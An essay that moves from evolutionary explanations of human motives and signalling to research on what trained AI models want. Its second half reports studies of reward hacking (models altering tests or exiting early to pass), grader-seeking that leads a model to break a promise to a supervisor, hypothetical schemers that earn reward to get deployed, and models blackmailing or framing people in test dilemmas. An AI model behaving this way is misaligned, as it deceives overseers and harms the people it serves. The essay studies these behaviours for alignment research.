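
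Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, defend a stricter form of the distinction. They count cultural transmission as a proximate mechanism, so an ultimate explanation of a trait people learn from each other would still have to show how the trait affects inclusive fitness.

The two camps also disagree about human cooperation. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, people chose whether to contribute to a common pool and could pay to punish those who did not. About 84% of participants paid to punish at least once, although punishing brought them no material benefit. Average contributions rose over time, whereas they usually fall without punishment. Critics of this research, including West, complained that its advocates treat willingness to punish as an evolutionary explanation of cooperation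 when it is only a mechanism. The philosopher Jack Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, replies that the advocates know this willingness itself needs an evolutionary explanation. They think that social norms spread by learning and then changed which genes natural selection favored.

Vromen also argues that reciprocal causation depends on the distinction it is supposed to undermine. Evolved capacities made culture possible, and culture then altered the conditions for later genetic evolution. Describing that sequence requires telling the two causes apart. Svensson (2017), in *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process*, adds that biologists working within the standard theory have long recognized such feedback.

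Culture is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky than feedback is, because it can shape behaviour without genetic selection or anyone's plan. Laland and colleagues point out that differences in inclusive fitness did not produce the long series of refinements from projectile points to electric motors. They may not explain the academic prose that started the dispute over signalling either. Suppose formal writers got more of the good jobs because they seemed clever, and young scholars copied the style of whoever got those jobs. Formality would spread because it signalled ability, even if no scholar had a gene for it or expected it to signal anything. It would vary between disciplines, as a strategy would, but it might persist after readers had stopped being impressed. Cultural variation is therefore weaker evidence of a strategy than Yudkowsky's account of rude managers suggests.

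### Self-deception and hidden motives

An evolutionary explanation does not usually reveal a hidden motive, but it can if the evolved trait is a way of hiding motives. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that natural selection favours some self-deception, because people who are unaware that they are deceiving others are less likely to give themselves away. Von Hippel and Trivers developed the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). Conscious liars may betray their intention, and lying takes mental effort. Someone who believes the false story avoids both problems.

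This theory combines an evolutionary claim, that the capacity for self-deception exists because it helped ancestors deceive others, with a cognitive claim, that people today hold false beliefs that serve something else they want. The cognitive claim is part of what self-deception means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a self-deceiver at the least acquires and keeps a false belief because of some motivation or emotion, despite evidence against it, and may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. A man who insists that his cough is nothing, but keeps finding reasons to put off an X-ray, fits this description.

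A false belief that was useful to our ancestors does not by itself show that people are hiding the truth from themselves. If selection made people overestimate their abilities, they could be wrong without any part of the brain having the right answer or wanting to hide it. But a suitor who deceives himself about his devotion may want a brief affair and be hiding that wish from himself.

Hanson wrote a popular book on hidden motives, *The Elephant in the Brain*, with Kevin Simler, a writer and software engineer (Simler and Hanson, 2017). They reverse-engineer people's motives from behaviour and conclude that our brains pursue our own interests while trying not to look selfish, and often hide this from our conscious minds. They write that humans are not merely capable of acting on hidden motives, but "designed to do it".

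Robin Hanson's word "designed" is about evolution, but his explanations are mostly about cognition, since they attribute motives to living people. They therefore need evidence of the motive as well as of the behaviour's selfish benefits, because an inherited response, an old habit or a copied custom can bring the same benefits without that motive. His explanation of medical care meets this requirement better than some of his others. He told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep. 35)* (2018), that people push medicine on others partly to show that they care, and that they pay little attention to which treatments work because their audience doesn't know either. He expected people to take more care to choose effective treatments if the audience were better informed. This prediction can be tested, and it is what we should expect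 if people are trying to make a good impression.

In the same conversation, Cowen asked why a 74-year-old would go to an art museum to signal anything, when humans did not evolve around museums. Hanson answered that evolution gave people responses to general cues, such as whether something is expensive or difficult to do, and that art triggers these responses. This could be true even of visitors who do not want to impress anyone. He also estimated that well over 90 percent of behaviour in rich societies "ultimately" traces back to signalling, which could be correct without 90 percent of behaviour having a hidden motive.

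Hanson had used "motive" in a broad sense for years. In *The Cynic's Conundrum* (2005), he wrote that even when high motives dominate conscious thought, a cynic can claim that low motives better explain the overall pattern of behaviour. He rejected the extreme view that people have only low motives and asked how much of their behaviour such motives explain. This is a reasonable question, but a pattern of behaviour can fit a motive that nobody has. For example, people eat sugar as if they were planning to survive a famine.

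### Nutrition and flavour

In *Authentic Signals* (November 2017), Hanson compared signalling to eating. People eat because they are hungry, but hardly anyone objects to the explanation that they also eat because they need nutrition. Yet when he suggested that people give opinions on many topics to seem high-status, someone replied that they "just naturally care" about a lot of things. Hanson thought both could be true. He noted that economists usually do not say in their papers whether the behaviour they explain is consciously intended, and he wondered why they should have to when the explanation is signalling.

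He guessed that people hear an accusation. Social norms mildly disapprove of trying to look good on purpose, much as they disapprove of bragging, so people defend themselves instead of considering the general claim. He was also less interested in conscious intent than most people, partly because he did not want to excuse harm that people find it convenient not to notice.

A reader objected that nutrition is the function of eating, while the description of Hanson's new book promised to expose our "ugly motives". This is a serious problem for the comparison, which holds that giving opinions is related to status as eating is related to nutrition. A hungry person does not secretly want nutrition, so if the comparison is right, a person giving opinions may have no hidden motive either. If they do have one, the comparison leaves it out.

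Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason, replied on Econlib that hunger is often the real reason why people eat. He suggested testing this by offering them a choice between flavour and nutrition. Many will stuff themselves with tasty food they know is unhealthy. He made the same point about sex, writing that the desire for it is often its "ultimate cause", and a commenter pointed out that the ultimate cause is reproduction. The commenter was using the term in the biologists' sense, while Caplan meant what people are after. His test supports Yudkowsky on what people are after, because it separates their goal from the evolved function and checks which one they follow.

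Caplan mainly argued that conscious desire decides whether signalling is wasteful. Standard economic models assume that people dislike sending the signal. If students sit through years of dull lectures only to prove their ability to employers, their boredom is a real loss, but the same arrangement could be close to ideal if they loved the lectures. Before writing *The Case Against Education*, he checked that most students do not enjoy their classes.

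The economist David Friedman commented that a signal stops being trustworthy if everyone enjoys sending it. Suppose a degree teaches nothing but raises a graduate's pay by 4 units, and studying causes able students 2 units of misery and less able students 6. Only the able enrol, so employers can identify them by their degrees, but studying makes them miserable. If everyone enjoyed studying, everyone would enrol and employers would learn nothing from the degree. If only the able enjoyed it, employers could still identify them, and they wouldn't be miserable. Caplan's ideal case is therefore possible, but it depends on which students enjoy studying.

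Hanson gave Cowen a different reason to think signalling can be wasteful even when people enjoy it. If men showed their strength by fighting battles every day, they might enjoy it until they died at 25, but society would still suffer a huge loss. He saw the problem with signalling as the losses people impose on one another. Caplan had accepted that signalling could be somewhat inefficient even among people who enjoy it, but he thought suffering made it a serious problem. An estimate of the total waste has to include both the suffering and the losses people impose on one another.

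Neither argument depends on whether people intend to signal. Caplan moves from "conscious intentions" to "conscious desire", but a bored student loses just as much if she has never heard of signalling, and a student who enjoys every lecture loses nothing even if she studies only to impress employers. Intentions matter when someone proposes a reform. Hanson told Cowen that policy analysts should understand hidden motives so that they can choose better institutions. If employers stopped rewarding degrees, students who wanted better jobs would have a reason to leave, while those following an inherited response or a family custom might stay. To predict how many would leave, Hanson would need to distinguish between these groups, which his general word does not do.

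## What a trained AI system wants

AI developers face a prediction problem like Hanson's. They shape a model by rewarding some of its behavior, and they need to know how it will act once the rewards stop or change. The distinction in Yudkowsky's 2009 post applies to trained models as well as to evolved brains, though the post does not discuss AI.

### Training in the place of selection

A chatbot runs on a language model, a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another model, and its score is the training objective.

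Training is analogous to natural selection in Yudkowsky's scheme, and the model's computation while answering to the brain's thinking. A rating that someone gave last year helps explain why the model has the weights it has, just as the illnesses of ancestors who ate dung help explain disgust, but the rating need not be among the model's goals. Here, a model "wants" something if it represents a goal or expectation that guides what it does now, whether or not it feels anything.

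Suppose a chatbot praises nearly every poem users show it, because the people who rated its answers during training gave praise higher scores. Those scores explain how training produced the flattery, whereas saying that the chatbot flatters because it expects approval is a claim about what it is computing now. If the chatbot comes to believe that nobody is rating the conversation, a trained habit of flattery should continue, but flattery that depends on expecting a rater's approval should decline.

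The result would be informative but not conclusive. A model that kept flattering after the raters had gone might want the approval of the user, who is still there. It might also want approval but have outdated beliefs about how to get it, like the parents who might calculate reproductive value from ancient figures. If the model stopped, training might have produced a habit of flattering only in conversations that look like the rated ones, and that habit could lapse without the model expecting anything.

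A better test would change what the model believes raters reward. If the model learns that raters now prefer blunt criticism, it should keep praising if praise is just a habit, but become blunt if it wants their approval. It might also become blunt if it wants to help users and takes the raters' preference as a sign of what helps. To separate these two motives, the test would have to make the model believe that raters want bluntness and users want praise.

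Researchers have built the training part of this example. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes training a small model on medical conversations in which sycophancy earns part of the reward. The researchers used this setup to compare ways of preventing sycophancy and did not investigate what a sycophantic model wants.

### A modest claim and a stronger one

Yudkowsky's boundary supports the claim that we can't infer an AI model's goal, or even whether it has one, from its training objective alone. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a game-playing agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

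In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for the stronger claim that a powerful AI's goals will very probably differ from the ones its trainers intended. This does not follow from the modest claim that the goals can differ. We can know that training for coins can produce an agent that doesn't want coins without knowing how often it will.

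*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, draws a distinction for AI similar to Yudkowsky's. It calls the score that training optimises the "base objective". If the trained model itself searches for ways to achieve some end, that end is its "mesa-objective". A model that only runs trained habits has no mesa-objective. The paper uses evolution and humans to illustrate how the two objectives can differ.

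AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce a model that wants reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) borrows Turner's example of a circuit that makes a robot grab rubbish when rubbish is near. If grabbing rubbish earns reward, training gives this circuit more influence, even though nothing in the circuit refers to reward.

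### Disputes over the comparison with evolution

Ancestral humans had no concept of fitness, but a language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning and can represent graders, scores and its own training. The claim that a model wants reward is therefore a hypothesis to test, not a confusion. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number, while data accompanying the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

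Another difference, according to the essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is that training on human writing gives models concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early, a head start that natural selection did not have. This makes the models' motives more likely to involve these concepts. But a model can understand honesty without being motivated by it, so the head start is only a reason for some optimism.

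In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that evolution is a poor guide to what training will produce. Selection shaped the genes that set up a brain's learning, while training adjusts the network itself, so he thought learning within a lifetime was the closer comparison. Someone who grows up with ice cream also has a brain that learned from different experiences than an ancestral human's did, so they are not the same as an ancestral human suddenly moved into a new environment.

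This weakens any attempt to estimate the chance of unintended goals from the history of human appetites. The gap between rewards and goals remains, though, because it also appears within a single lifetime. A girl whose parents give her sweets for tidying her room may come to want sweets, her parents' approval or a tidy room, or may just tidy out of habit.

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala objected to the idea that evolution had a target. He argued that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that the favoured traits vary with the environment. On this view, people's use of condoms is not evidence that evolution aimed at fitness and missed. The objection doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's boundary, which never depended on evolution having aims. AI training differs from evolution here because developers do have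 intentions, which a model can fail to share.

### Working out which motives training favours

Someone who wants to defend the stronger claim needs a way to estimate which goals training tends to produce. Mallen and Shlegeris try to reason from selection to motives, much as evolutionary psychologists do. They imagine a coding model whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model that judges its work. Patterns of computation that lead to rewarded actions gain influence. They ask which motives would do best under these conditions, and identify three candidates:

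- The model might seek reward, or something closely tied to gaining influence through training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) notes that reward is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about how to serve some further end.
- It might be a schemer, which wants something that its deployment would help it achieve, such as having more paperclips in the distant future. It earns reward so that developers will deploy it.
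- It might have a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests in some settings and pleasing the judge in others, which together earn a high score.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) emphasises that all three could behave alike in training and very differently afterwards. Mallen and Shlegeris describe one way to tell some of them apart: developers could credibly offer high reward for a harmful action. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to train the tendency out of it. A schemer would have a reason to decline, because accepting might stop it from being deployed.

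Their reasoning gives the stronger claim some support. If disobeying instructions sometimes earns more reward, training favours motives other than obedience. But they do not expect training to find the highest-scoring motive. Models keep much of what they learned from human text, and many never try the tricks that would earn the most reward. The intended goals may also have an advantage because developers make them prominent in the training material. So we can use selection to list candidate motives, but not to estimate reliably how likely each one is.

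Mallen and Shlegeris also use "motivation" more loosely than Yudkowsky would. They mean a description of the model's behaviour that helps predict it, with no claim about internal mechanisms. Even a tendency to close every open bracket in code counts. By that definition, a chatbot that flatters out of habit has a motivation to praise poems, but we would still need to ask whether the chatbot internally represents anyone's approval.

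### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

The cleanest test of the rude managers would have changed only their beliefs about rudeness. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, tried the equivalent with language models. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents rather than stating the grader's preferences in a prompt, which a capable model may recognise as a test.

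One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a certain style of Python code and another party, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, that preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the preferences. The styles were trivial matters such as single or double quotation marks. If R is how often the model uses single quotation marks, the basic measure is:

R(grader wants single, users want double) − R(grader wants double, users want single)

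A positive result means the model sides with the grader over the users. The test requires the two to disagree because, in an earlier version with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style.

The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

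They then applied the method to four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, a run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader grew during training. Preferences between the other parties changed much less, so the later snapshots had not simply become more willing to obey anyone the documents described.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a task. When the documents had said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents had reversed those preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

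By the standard of recomputation, this is good evidence that an expectation about the grader was guiding the late snapshot, because a fixed habit of breaking promises would not change so strongly with new information about what earns reward. But the researchers inferred the motive from behaviour, and they acknowledge that a model that wants approval for its own sake would look the same as one that wants it to protect some other goal. Their evidence about the effect of continued training also comes from a single run and mostly from short tasks.

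The method gave a similar result for models that had learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the grading, for example by altering the tests instead of solving the problem. On short Python tasks, OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference on one style, while a version trained to hack shifted 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues inferred that the hacking models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy graders.

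Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), drew a more limited conclusion after training the same two models to hack. Their models sought reward more often in unfamiliar tasks, but unevenly. In a maze task, the models rarely looked for the file that calculated their score, though they exploited it successfully when they did. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight drive to use them, since a general drive for reward should have produced more even results.

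These findings are compatible. One group of models was given the grader's preferences in invented documents, while the other group often had to discover them. A model may follow a grader's preferences once it knows them without making much effort to find out what they are.

### The same hack under different instructions

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack in the company's coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests, including ones for sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Yudelson and Ivanov write that one of the remedies that worked was "inoculation prompting", which means describing the hack as acceptable in the training instructions.

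At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the main result, and reported their work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They gave publicly available models programming problems with three loopholes, such as ending the program before the tests could fail. Some models learned about the loopholes from invented documents. Others read about them in a prompt that asked the models not to use them, but training still rewarded these models when they used a loophole to pass the tests.

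The models learned to hack fairly consistently, but this did not reliably make them misbehave in other ways. In the four prompted runs that produced the worst examples, the rate of misaligned answers averaged between 4.0% and 6.4% across six tests. One small model that had both the documents and the prompt reached 14.8%, mainly because it misbehaved in 71% of trials on a test about framing a colleague.

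The effect of instructions is clearer in simpler experiments. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models learned from code written to cheat its tests, some with an added instruction to care only about passing the tests. When the researchers removed the instruction, these models cheated less and solved more problems correctly than models trained without it. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models hacked nearly 100% of the time during reinforcement learning with a prompt that described a loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed the description.

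Both experiments measured behaviour, which more than one motive could explain. A model that cheats when the instructions invite cheating may have learned to do what people ask, or it may have learned to cheat whenever a certain kind of text appears. Describing the loophole and asking the model not to use it would help to separate these explanations, because only the second kind of model would keep cheating.

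Yudelson and Ivanov tried the opposite of inoculation. They told models already trained to hack that hacking was terrible, but kept rewarding the hacking. It dipped briefly and then recovered. If this had taught the models to defy good instructions in general, they should have behaved worse elsewhere, but their behavior elsewhere hardly changed. The models never mentioned the warning in the transcripts the researchers read, so they may have learned to ignore it.

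### Teaching reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) kept the behaviour in their training examples the same and changed the reasoning that went with it. They worked largely with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests, fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

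Training on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then produced new examples by instructing the assistant to consider its ethical obligations, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in these examples too, but discussed its values more often. Training on the best set of these examples reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

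In another set of examples, users described their own ethical problems and the assistant advised them, so the AI faced no dilemma itself. This set worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did better on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

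Practice at giving advice improved the model's own behaviour, which a rule against misbehaving in a familiar kind of dilemma cannot explain. The training must have changed something more general, perhaps a concern for honesty or a tendency to act like a certain character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in one of the test stories had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly attached to that character. The reasoning in the examples was also an explanation written for users, and even an admirable explanation may not be what causes the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often the model misbehaved, and they say they lack a complete explanation of why their methods work.

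### Looking for motives inside the model

Researchers have begun to look inside AI models for counterparts of unconscious motives. A reader commenting on the LessWrong summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking* quoted results from Anthropic's technical report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In some coding tasks, Anthropic's researchers found internal activity suggesting that the model expected a grader, even though it had not mentioned one. When they suppressed this activity, the model did fewer of the things that graders reward, and its score fell.

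This is more direct evidence than behaviour alone, because the researchers changed something inside the model and saw an effect. But the effect was mostly on style and presentation, and they found no great increase in misbehaviour. Most of the time, the model seemed only to believe that it would be graded. A student can know that a teacher will mark an essay and still write it for other reasons. In some cases, though, the evidence suggested that the model was acting to satisfy a grader it believed was there.
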